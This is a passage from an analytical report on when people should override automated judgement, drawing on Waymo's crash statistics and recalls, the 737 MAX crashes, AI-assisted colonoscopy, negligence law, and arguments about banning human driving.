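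Successful machine interventions are also easy to miss. A driver whose car brakes half a second early may not notice, whereas a fighter pilot who wakes up in a climbing aircraft can report what happened and has flight data to confirm it. PARTS could detect successful automatic braking only by finding fewer crashes across millions of vehicles.

The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew successfully overrode MCAS on the same aircraft but reported little of it. They were flying to Jakarta, with an off-duty pilot in the cockpit, when the same faulty sensor triggered the system. The captain cut power to the tail motor, and they completed the flight by adjusting the tail by hand. Their maintenance report mentioned that the speed and altitude displays disagreed, but not the shaking column or the switches they had used to regain control. Engineers worked on the reported problems, and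 the aircraft took off again the next morning.

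## How the comparison changes as machines and people change

Boeing rewrote MCAS after the two 737 MAX crashes, so the old version's record is a poor guide to the new one. Most evidence about machine judgement becomes outdated in the same way, because engineers keep changing the machines. People also change, partly because of the machines they use. Whether any advantage people have today will last depends on its source.

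### Which human advantages could last

In the formal models, the most useful overrides came from information that the person had and the machine lacked. Much of that information can be sent to the machine once somebody builds a way to do it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis waited at dark traffic lights for a remote worker to confirm that they could go. A person at the same junction could have seen from the dark shop windows that the power was out. Waymo can now mark a whole region as blacked out, which gives its cars much the same information.

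Some private information will stay private because it is too recent, too rare or too personal for anyone to transmit. The parent on the flooded road could tell the car that an oncoming driver says the bridge is out. But the car would need a way to judge whether the parent's report is reliable, because on another night the parent might claim that the water is shallow in order to get through. Better sensors also give the machine more private information. If the car gains an accurate depth sensor, the parent's view through the windscreen becomes less useful, even though the parent sees as well as before.

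Common sense is general knowledge of how the world works that helps someone handle new situations. A person who sees cones and workers in bright vests can guess that the lane ahead may have no surface. Meehl's formulas had no common sense. Models trained on large amounts of text and video have some, and more training will probably enable them to handle most of the examples people can think of. Nobody knows how much of a gap would remain, because nobody can write a test of situations that nobody has anticipated. People's common sense is also easy to overrate, since they drive into floods and can handle an unfamiliar emergency as badly as a machine does.

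Knowing a particular child means knowing what is normal for that child. Suppose healthy children of a certain age breathe between 20 and 40 times a minute, but this child nearly always breathes 20 to 24 times a minute when asleep. A monitor that uses only the child's age would classify a sleeping rate of 34 as normal, though it would alarm a parent. A monitor that had recorded the child for a month could also detect the change. The parent would still have an advantage while the machine's record was short, which is when P-WIN missed the most emergencies, and in noticing signs that no sensor measures, such as the child no longer laughing at a familiar joke.

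Human drivers will probably lose the advantage of local knowledge sooner. A fleet that covers a street hundreds of times a day can gather more information about it than any resident, though it will have little information about a lane it has never driven.

Better sensors can't replace responsibility for the outcome, because responsibility isn't a way of detecting danger. A parent who will have to live with the result may look harder at the water than a stranger would, though exhaustion or panic can cancel that extra care. Even if a machine judged depth better than every parent, someone would still have to decide how much risk a faster journey is worth. The cost ratio L depends on what people value, so more data about water will not determine it.

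### Three years of Waymo's figures

If driverless cars were getting steadily safer relative to human drivers, the trend should be easiest to see in Waymo's published results. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) began the series and covered the first 7.1 million driverless miles. Waymo has since updated the figures regularly.

| Miles up to | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
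|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 7.1 | 0.41 | 2.80 | 85% lower |
| December 2025 | 170.7 | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% lower |
| June 2026 | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |

Waymo's safety lead over human drivers held, but did not visibly grow, while its fleet drove 38 times as far and expanded from three metropolitan areas to five. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) quotes the company as stressing "consistency". That description is fair, and maintaining the lead was an achievement for a service that kept entering new areas.

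The first figure is too uncertain to support a finer comparison. A rate of 0.41 per million miles over 7.1 million miles is only three crashes, when human drivers would have had about 20. Because the count is so small, the true reduction could have been from about 56 to 97 percent. One more injury crash would have lowered the estimate from 85 to 80 percent.

In October 2024, Waymo also began weighting the human benchmark towards the districts where its taxis drive most (Waymo, 2025). This raised the human injury-crash rate by 29 percent, from 2.97 to 3.84 per million miles. The same adjustment would raise the early figure of 85 percent to about 89 percent, and Waymo's lead would then seem to have shrunk since that early period. But Waymo also started counting crashes with injuries of unknown severity, which added several older cases. If just one of them happened in the first 7.1 million miles,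 the early figure would fall back to about 84 percent.

The totals are cumulative, so they respond slowly to any recent improvement. Subtracting the December 2025 figures from those of June 2026 leaves about 61 injury crashes in 100.6 million miles, or 0.61 per million, compared with 0.71 up to December. The drop is encouraging, but it could easily be luck, and Waymo may have revised some older cases in between. The total for crashes causing serious injury or death was about three in both editions, so the latest 100 million miles seem to have added none so far. Even at the earlier rate, there was about a one-in-six chance of that, and some police reports may be outstanding.

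The lead may also be nearing a limit. According to Waymo, 88 of its roughly 183 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and the insurance institute's study suggests that the Waymo car was usually in front. If better software prevented every other kind of crash but none of these, the reduction in injury crashes would stop at about 91 percent. Waymo might avoid some of these collisions by braking more gently, but most of the remaining improvement would have to come from the drivers behind.

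### What new conditions exposed

An average over hundreds of millions of miles can look steady even if a car handles one hazard badly. Since late 2025, Waymo's cars have had trouble with school buses, floods, construction zones and a power cut, but these weaknesses barely show in the company's injury totals.

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and wait until it has finished loading. Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. A car waiting for a school bus could then calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive past. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo had updated all the affected cars by 17 November, but CBT News reports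 another incident on 1 December.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another case, involving a human mistake in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove on past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The car's first response was correct, and the worker consulted as a safeguard reversed it.

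The flood case resembles the invented one in this report. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to deep water on a road with a 40-mile-an-hour limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going. It had detected enough to justify stopping, but its rule for acting on what it detected was wrong. A passenger would have been right to override that decision, and would have needed no special skill at judging floods to do so.

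Waymo's first remedy was to keep its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. This is sensible, but it limits where and when the cars drive without improving their judgement of water. If next year's crash record includes few floods, this restriction may be the reason.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned freeway works. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars learned of closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. The cars in Phoenix lacked information about planned closures, which better data could supply. It is harder to attribute the Bay Area failure to missing data, because cones across a lane are visible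 to anyone on the spot.

The power cut revealed a different weakness, because many cars depended on the same few people. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that day. But some cars also requested human confirmation, and by about 5 p.m. the requests were arriving faster than remote workers could answer them. In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among 829 cars. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, and more than 96 percent of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

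A sudden rise in requests for help can overwhelm such a system. In a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars, if each car asks for help once an hour and an answer takes 30 seconds, seven workers can just about keep up. If a blackout makes each car ask every five minutes, the company needs 80. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage was a failure of operational management more than of the cars' software, and asked what would have happened in an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the federal government should require backup remote operations for such emergencies.

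### One fault, thousands of cars

Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake whenever they meet the same conditions, whereas human drivers make different mistakes at different times.

Suppose 4,000 cars approach a flooded road on each of 100 nights. If every human driver independently has a 1 percent chance of driving in, about 40 will do so each night. Now suppose a fleet's software fails only in the particular light and rain of one night in 100, and all 4,000 cars drive in that night. Both groups average 40 cars a night, but someone who watched the fleet for 50 nights would have about a 60 percent chance of seeing no mistakes at all. Real cars differ in position, speed and view, so they rarely all fail together. Still, shared software explains seven cars entering construction lanes on one day much better than seven separate lapses do.

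A good record is therefore weaker evidence against a shared fault than the number of miles suggests. Each software release may also introduce a new fault, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. Waymo's crash totals combine many releases, including some no longer in use, so a passenger who relies on the totals assumes that the current version is at least as safe as earlier ones.

Because the cars share software, engineers can also fix a fault in all of them quickly. Waymo's engineers could change the behaviour of more than 3,000 cars within two weeks of starting the update, whereas no one can correct every human driver who passes stopped school buses.

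| Fault | Cars recalled | First event described | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | 3,067 | 22 September 2025 | New software in every car by 17 November |
| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | 20 April 2026 | Restrictions the same day, with the final remedy still in development in May |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 11 April 2026 | New software in every car by 29 June |

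The speed of a repair depends on somebody recognising the fault, and installing the update may be the quickest part. Waymo started updating its cars about six weeks after the first known school-bus event. Boeing had an explanation for the Lion Air crash within weeks, but a second 737 MAX crashed before the company had changed the software. A repair is itself a new release, so a careful operator will install it in a small part of the fleet first, as Waymo did in November, even though the old fault will last a little longer in the other cars.

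### People change too

The human benchmark improves as people buy cars with driver assistance. By a rough calculation, automatic emergency braking alone would make little difference to Waymo's lead. Waymo says that rear-end crashes are about a quarter of the total, and the braking systems prevent about half of them. If no human-driven car had the feature today and all of them gained it, human crashes would fall by about 12 percent. The same drop in injury crashes would reduce Waymo's lead from 82 to about 80 percent. The real change would be smaller because many cars already have the feature, and because fewer drivers would run into Waymo's cars from behind.

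Other tools may make people worse at working alone. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterwards. This is a fall of six percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5.

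One explanation is that doctors who had got used to the AI's prompts searched less carefully without them. But the study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, replied that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, so tired or hurried doctors might have missed more. Even when using the AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, which is below the rate before anyone had it. Since such tools usually raise detection, either the doctors lost more skill than the AI made up for, or the later patients or working conditions were different.

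The study is therefore a reason to look for lost skill, but it doesn't establish that AI caused it. A hospital could learn more by randomly assigning some doctors to practise regularly without AI, then testing everyone without it on similar patients. It would also need to know how quickly the skill returns and how often the AI will be unavailable. A small loss of unaided skill might be acceptable if the AI is almost always available and improves detection when it is.

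If cars drive themselves in ordinary conditions and hand over control in snow or flood, people will drive less often, and mostly when driving is hardest. A manufacturer that plans to rely on people in those conditions should estimate how well they will drive after years with little practice, because today's crash rates come from people who drive nearly every day.

### What forecasters expect

Some researchers expect machines to become better than people at nearly everything, including judging danger. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. Their combined forecast was a 10 percent chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes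 AI overtaking people in most intellectual work before the end of the decade.

Such dates are weak evidence. A similar survey a year earlier put the 50 percent date at 2060 rather than 2047. When Grace and colleagues asked instead when all human occupations would become fully automatable, the 50 percent date was 2116. The two questions are closely related, so the 69-year gap suggests that the answers depend heavily on the wording.

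People who expect lasting gaps usually point to rare cases. Koopman has argued since at least 2018 that fixing surprises one at a time may not make a car safe enough if there are too many kinds of surprise. Suppose a fleet at first meets a surprise it can't handle once every million miles, and engineers fix each kind after it first appears. If there are only ten kinds, all equally common, it will take about 30 million miles on average to see them all. If there are a million kinds, engineers will have fixed about 270 after the fleet has driven as far as Waymo has, and surprises will be almost as frequent as at the start. More general models could avoid this problem by handling many related kinds of surprise at once, and the main dispute is whether they do so reliably.

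Waymo's recalls show that a fleet can drive more than 100 million miles and still mishandle ordinary hazards such as school buses, floods and roadworks. These hazards are not extremely rare, so the recalls don't show that the second picture is right.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason to doubt that machines will pull far ahead of people. They argue that some outcomes are too unpredictable for anyone to forecast well, and they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The COMPAS experiments suggest that reoffending may be similarly hard to predict. But a good enough sensor can measure the depth of water on a road, so a large and lasting machine advantage is more plausible there.

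### Accurate judgement with the wrong aim

A machine can estimate a danger correctly and still act badly if its designers gave it the wrong priorities. The report on the construction-zone recall of 2026 gives this as one of two possible causes. The cars may have failed to recognise the construction zones, may have been "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or both. Better recognition would correct the first fault but might not correct the second. A car that puts avoiding debris above staying out of a closed lane will enter the closed lane more consistently as it gets better at detecting debris.

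This affects which of the machine's outputs a person should defer to. The parent may have good reasons to accept the car's estimate of the water's depth, but those reasons don't apply to its decision about whether to cross, which also depends on how its designers weighed delay against the risk of drowning. If the car displayed its estimate separately from its decision, the parent could accept the estimate and still question the decision. If it shows only the decision, the parent can't tell whether the car has estimated that the water is shallow or has detected deep water and is driving on at reduced speed.

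## When overriding a machine is reckless in law and ethics

A parent who accepts the car's estimate of the depth but rejects its decision is not reckless just because they turn out to be wrong. Courts, and ordinary people judging morally, assess a risky decision mainly by what the person who made it knew and why they acted, and only partly by the outcome.

### Negligence and recklessness

UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* gives the main definitions from a template that many American states have used for their criminal laws. Under the Code, someone who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk" is reckless if, given the purpose of their act and the facts they knew, doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Negligence involves the same kind of risk, but the person fails to notice it when they should have. A driver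 who reads a flood warning and drives on may be reckless, while one who never looks at the display may be negligent.

In civil courts, which award compensation, negligence means any lack of reasonable care. Open Casebook, an online law textbook, says the Code and many jurisdictions require a more serious lapse before they punish negligence as a crime. A parent could therefore owe compensation for a mistake that was not criminal.

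Under the Code, a mistake about the facts is a defence if it means that the person lacked the required state of mind. A parent who honestly thinks the car is showing yesterday's warning is not consciously disregarding today's flood, though the belief may be careless. But a parent can believe that the road is probably safe and still know that it may not be. In the earlier worked example, a driver who saw nothing wrong and took the machine's warning for a false alarm would be right 92 percent of the time. Driving a child down a road with an 8 percent chance of deep water to save twenty minutes could still be reckless, even if the road turned out to be passable.

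The Hawaii State Legislature's *Commentary on §702-206* quotes the Code's chief drafter, who wrote that people may create even substantial risks without being reckless when the risks serve a proper purpose, and gave surgery as an example. A surgeon whose patient dies in a dangerous but necessary operation has not been reckless.

Overriding a machine that has better judgement is not in itself reckless. A navigation app usually predicts traffic better than a driver does, but a driver who ignores it risks only arriving late.

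### Five conditions for a reckless override

Applying the Code's definition to machines gives five conditions that together make an override reckless. They are an interpretation and do not come from any statute.

Overriding a machine is reckless in itself only if there is evidence that the machine judges that kind of danger better than people do in similar conditions. Waymo's crash record would not establish this for deep water, because it includes hardly any crashes on wet roads. A driver who enters a current that anyone could see was too strong can still be reckless, but that fault does not depend on whether the driver overrode a machine with better judgement.

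To be reckless, the person must also know about the machine's record. Someone who has never heard how accurate a flood sensor is cannot consciously disregard its accuracy, though they may be negligent if the information was readily available. Manufacturers therefore have some influence over how much blame a driver deserves, because a driver learns far more from a measured depth on a display than from an unexplained amber light. A driver who has seen many false warnings might also sincerely conclude that a good sensor is unreliable, which would make the driver less blameworthy but would not reduce the danger.

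Overriding the machine is reckless only if there is no specific evidence that this case is an exception. A depth marker showing shallow water or a report from someone who has just crossed would count as evidence, but the parent's own impression of the water would not, because of the exception problem.

Overriding a machine is reckless only if the possible harm is serious. A one percent chance of drowning is not trivial, unlike a one percent chance of a wet carpet. The formal models include a cost threshold for this reason.

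Finally, obeying the machine must not be more dangerous than overriding it. A pilot, for example, may depart from a collision advisory to avoid a mountain. The comparison must include the person's other options, such as waiting, taking another road or phoning for an ambulance. An emergency does not justify driving into the water if an ambulance could reach the child just as soon.

Overriding a machine's all-clear will seldom meet these conditions, because a needless stop usually does little harm. Stopping dead in the fast lane of a motorway on a vague feeling might meet them. Deferring to the machine can also be reckless. A driver consciously disregards a risk if they can see that the water ahead is over the bonnets of parked cars but let the car drive in because it has given no warning.

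### The parent at the water, twice

Suppose the child has a mild fever and is sleeping normally. The car warns of deep water, using a sensor that the parent knows is more accurate than drivers on roads like this one. The other route takes twenty minutes longer. The parent thinks the road looks fine and presses "continue anyway". This override meets all five conditions, and it is reckless even if the car gets through. Luck affects how much harm the parent does, and usually what a prosecutor can charge, but it doesn't make the decision better.

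Now suppose the child has stopped responding and is struggling to breathe. The parent has just watched a similar car drive through the water, which in the earlier example lowered the chance of danger to a little under 0.8 percent. An emergency operator says that an ambulance could not bring help sooner than the parent could reach it by the longer route. If deep water would kill both parent and child, driving on would cause about 1.5 deaths per 100 such decisions. If the delay would raise the child's chance of dying by 5 percentage points, taking the longer route would cause 5 deaths per 100. Overriding the machine is therefore justified, and would remain so even if the car then hit a hole that the other car had missed.

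The emergency alone does not justify the override. If the parent had not seen another car cross, and had only their own view of the road as evidence against the warning, the chance of danger would be about 8 percent and driving on would cause about 16 deaths per 100 decisions. Turning round would be the better choice, however ill the child looked. But a terrified parent who drove on would have had a proper purpose and only a few seconds to think. It seems harsh to call driving on a gross departure from what a law-abiding person would do in the same situation, so this override may be wrong without being reckless.

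### A duty to use the better tool

The parent is at fault for ignoring the machine, but someone can also be at fault for never having had one, as the owner of two American tugboats was.

In March 1928, the tugs *Hooper* and *Montrose* were each towing three coal barges up the Atlantic coast. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather, ran into a gale the next day, and each lost a barge. A weather station at Arlington broadcast forecasts twice a day, and any ship with a radio could receive them. The tugs' masters had brought their own radios aboard, but neither worked. Four other tows had taken shelter, partly because of the morning forecast.

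Few companies on that coast supplied radios, and earlier courts had sometimes accepted an industry's usual practice as a defence. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) rejected that defence, writing that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. A reliable receiver was cheap, and a tug pulling half a mile of heavy barges had no other way to learn of such weather in time. The court held the tugs liable.

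The judgement required the tugs to be able to receive the forecast, but it did not require their masters to obey every forecast. Hand separately concluded that prudent masters would have taken shelter had they heard the evening report. The *Montrose*'s master had testified that he would have done so. Once the storm had broken, the masters decided not to turn back, and Hand let that decision stand because it was not a plain error.

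Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, trace the modern American test for negligence to another of Hand's opinions, from 1947. Under this test, a company is negligent if it forgoes a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a radio costs $200 a year and has a one-in-100 chance each year of saving a $50,000 barge. The radio prevents an expected loss of $500 a year, so a company that goes without one is negligent.

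Froomkin and colleagues predict that malpractice law will require doctors to use diagnostic AI once it is demonstrably better than they are. American courts used to protect doctors who followed professional custom, but many states have dropped that protection, and courts have quickly come to expect doctors to use some new tools. In 1910, a Washington state court treated taking an X-ray as extreme care, but by 1928 an Oregon court had accepted that failing to take one could be evidence of negligence. AI could spread even faster because a hospital can send its scans to a computer elsewhere without buying new equipment.

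The law can also adopt a tool too soon. Early studies suggested that electronic monitoring of a baby's heartbeat during labour would halve deaths, intellectual disability and cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined that claim, but malpractice verdicts based on it continued. A duty to use a machine should therefore depend on evidence about patients' outcomes, not just on promising early accuracy.

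Once the machine is the legal standard, a doctor who overrides it takes what Froomkin and colleagues call a "terrible malpractice risk". The doctor would still have to step in if the machine gave a plainly absurd diagnosis. Doctors would therefore have good reason to correct absurd errors but let plausible ones pass, even though a plausible error may be just as dangerous to the patient.

One remedy they consider is to protect doctors who override the machine unless they are grossly negligent, while keeping them liable for failing to override when they should have. They expect this would lead doctors to override too often, harming patients whom the machine had diagnosed correctly. They prefer a standard that requires both the machine's diagnosis and a meaningful review by a doctor. Their main reason is that if machines make all the diagnoses, future machines will learn from records of earlier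 machines' decisions, and nobody may notice a mistake that all of them repeat.

That benefit goes mostly to future patients, and current patients may be worse off as a result. In the experiments described earlier, when the AI was a better judge than people, people using it often did worse than the AI alone. A hospital could get some of the same benefit at less risk by having doctors diagnose a random sample of cases independently and investigating any disagreements with the AI before anyone acts on them.

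### How mock jurors judge doctors who disagree with AI

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist being sued for missing an abnormality on a scan. Some read that an AI system had found the abnormality, and others that the AI had missed it too. The table gives the percentage who held the radiologist liable, as reported in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, an article by AZmed, which sells such systems.

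| Missed abnormality | AI had also missed it | AI had found it |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeding in the brain | 50.0% | 72.9% |
| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Some of the extra blame may come from hindsight, because the jurors knew the AI had been right. But some of it is reasonable, since an alert gives a radiologist a reason to look again.

When jurors in the brain case learned that half of the AI's alerts were false, the share who held the radiologist liable fell from 72.9 to 48.8 percent. The jurors may have been too forgiving, because a patient the AI flags still has an even chance of bleeding in the brain and needs a very careful second look.

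*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims* describes a further experiment, with 282 participants, that tested whether the radiologist's own conduct mattered. AJMC (2026) reports that jurors may be more sympathetic to a radiologist who reads a scan twice instead of once when AI is involved. Nearly 75 percent of participants thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care after a single reading, compared with 53 percent after two, although the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both cases.

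Reading a scan twice may well catch errors, but a hospital that added a hurried second reading to protect itself in court might reduce its liability without helping any patients. These results also come from individuals reading short invented cases, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another. Every radiologist in these cases had missed something, so the figures don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who accepted a false alert and ordered harmful treatment. Michael Bernstein, who worked on both studies, says in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that people's perceptions of AI are changing quickly.

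### Who answers for the car under British law

Britain has tried to settle responsibility for self-driving cars before cases reach a jury. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates the role of "user-in-charge", a person who is in the vehicle and in a position to control it but is not doing so, while an authorised self-driving feature is on. With some exceptions, the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the car drives.

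According to the law firm Shoosmiths' summary, *Automated Vehicles Act*, an authorised self-driving entity, such as the manufacturer, is instead responsible for how the car drives. If nobody needs to be ready to take control, as with a robotaxi, an operator must also oversee the car. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* adds that this operator needs a licence, and that a public register will name the entity responsible for each authorised vehicle.

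Despite the immunity, someone who has taken back control can still be guilty if the offence also results from driving that falls below the standard the Act expects of "a careful and competent driver". The immunity also does not cover the driver's condition or qualifications. Under this scheme, if the car drove itself into the flood, the self-driving entity would be responsible. If the parent took the wheel and drove in, a court would ask whether a careful and competent driver would have done so, and the car's warning would presumably be part of the evidence.

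The Act also has a requirement similar to the condition about the operating domain. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, each authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances in which a feature can drive the car. The government must also write its safety principles with the aim of making self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

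Much of this is not yet in operation. The user-in-charge section did not take effect when the Act became law, and according to a notice on the official online text, some provisions still have not. Shoosmiths says the government will need to write many more regulations. In 2026, the Department for Transport was still proposing how to apply the "careful and competent" standard. The immunity may therefore not yet cover British drivers.

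### Whether people should still be allowed to drive

If overriding a safer machine on one journey can be reckless, driving at all might become reckless once machines are safer on every journey. Sparrow and Howard (2017) argue in *When human beings are like drunk robots* that it would. In their view, companies should not sell driverless cars while the cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Once the cars are safer for third parties, a person who drives exposes others to an avoidable risk, much as a drunk driver does now, and the law should eventually forbid human driving.

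They expect lawsuits to push the law in that direction. An injured pedestrian might sue a driver who switched off a safer system, or sue a manufacturer for fitting a steering wheel at all. They think governments are more likely to ban manual controls in new cars than to outlaw every existing car, since people keep cars for about a decade and some are attached to driving.

Bhargava and Berkey make this argument more carefully in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*. Their main premise is that if two ways of reaching the same goal are equally available, effective and costly, a person must not choose the one that is significantly more dangerous to others. They suggest that even a 5 or 10 percent greater risk would be significant across a large population. In the insurance institute's study, human drivers had about three times as many crashes per mile as Waymo's cars.

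But most people do not yet have the choice the premise describes. Bhargava and Berkey consider only cars that can drive anywhere without human attention, and Waymo's cars are limited to particular areas. It is unfair to tell people to stop driving because a robotaxi company operates in another city.

People who object on grounds of liberty can point out that societies already accept avoidable deaths for convenience. Speed limiters would save many lives, yet governments have not generally made them compulsory. Sparrow and Howard reply that a limiter takes something away from drivers, whereas a driverless car frees them from a chore, so the public will be less sympathetic to people who refuse one. That is a prediction about public opinion and does not show that refusing is wrong. A better reply is that liberty gives people a much stronger right to risk their own lives than to risk a stranger's.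 Someone who drives for pleasure could object that a driverless car does not provide that pleasure, but would then have to explain why it justifies endangering people who don't share it, when driving on private tracks would avoid most of the problem.

Careful drivers have a different complaint, which is that a ban on human driving could make their own cars crash more often. Suppose 90 careful drivers cause one crash each over some period and 10 reckless ones cause 31 each, for a total of 400. If all 100 switch to machines that cause two crashes each, the total falls to 200, but the careful drivers' cars crash twice as often as before. Sparrow and Howard expect machines to become safer than the best drivers soon after they become safer than average ones, and think governments should in any case reduce the total. But in this example, switching only the 10 reckless drivers would cut the total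 to 110, so banning only them would be better than banning everyone, provided the authorities could identify them in advance.

Accountability is another worry, because a human driver who kills someone can be questioned and punished. Sparrow and Howard answer that all cars running the same software in effect have the same driver, and that the engineering team behind the software is responsible. The British Act shows that a legislature can assign legal responsibility to a company. It may be harder to find an individual who deserves blame for a fault that hundreds of engineers contributed to. That difficulty matters to victims' families, but only a very strong interest in blame would justify more deaths.

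Unequal access is a stronger objection to a ban introduced early. A rural worker with an old car might lose a job if driving became illegal before affordable driverless transport reached the area. Bhargava and Berkey make their argument conditional on equal availability and equal cost, including inconvenience. They add that people should probably give up driving even if the alternative cost slightly more, provided that it was much safer for others. However, driverless cars would improve access for people who cannot drive because of age or disability.

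Removing the steering wheel would also remove a human veto, which might be the last defence against a fault shared by thousands of cars. Sparrow and Howard doubt that ordinary people could use this veto well, because they expect passengers to stop paying attention, lose their skill at driving and react too late in an emergency. This is a good reason not to rely on passengers to steer, but a much weaker reason to stop them from asking the car to pull over. Asking takes no driving skill, and in the formal models it was the kind of override that helped most when missed dangers were very harmful. A country could end human driving and still require a stop button, as long as the car chose a safe place to stop.

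### Risk to people who have not agreed to it

An adult who drives alone into a flood mostly risks their own life, although rescuers may have to follow. With a child in the back, the chance of deep water is the same, but the risk is no longer only the parent's to accept. Parents have authority to take risks for a child, and the best justification is that the child stands to benefit. In the emergency, the child faces the danger but also gains from reaching hospital sooner. When the child has only a mild fever, the parent gains most of the twenty minutes while the child bears much of the risk, so the override is harder to justify at any given level of danger.

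Strangers have an even stronger claim, because they usually gain nothing from the journey. Bhargava and Berkey's premise reflects this by counting only risks to others, so it does not forbid riding a motorcycle merely because it endangers the rider. Pedestrians have not agreed to share the road with either human drivers or driverless cars. Since both put them at risk, their lack of consent is a reason to choose whichever is safer.

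It also matters who bears the remaining risk. If driverless cars halved deaths overall but killed more cyclists, cyclists could reasonably object that they had been put in more danger to make other people safer. The insurance institute's study included too few collisions with cyclists to rule out an increase in cyclist deaths.
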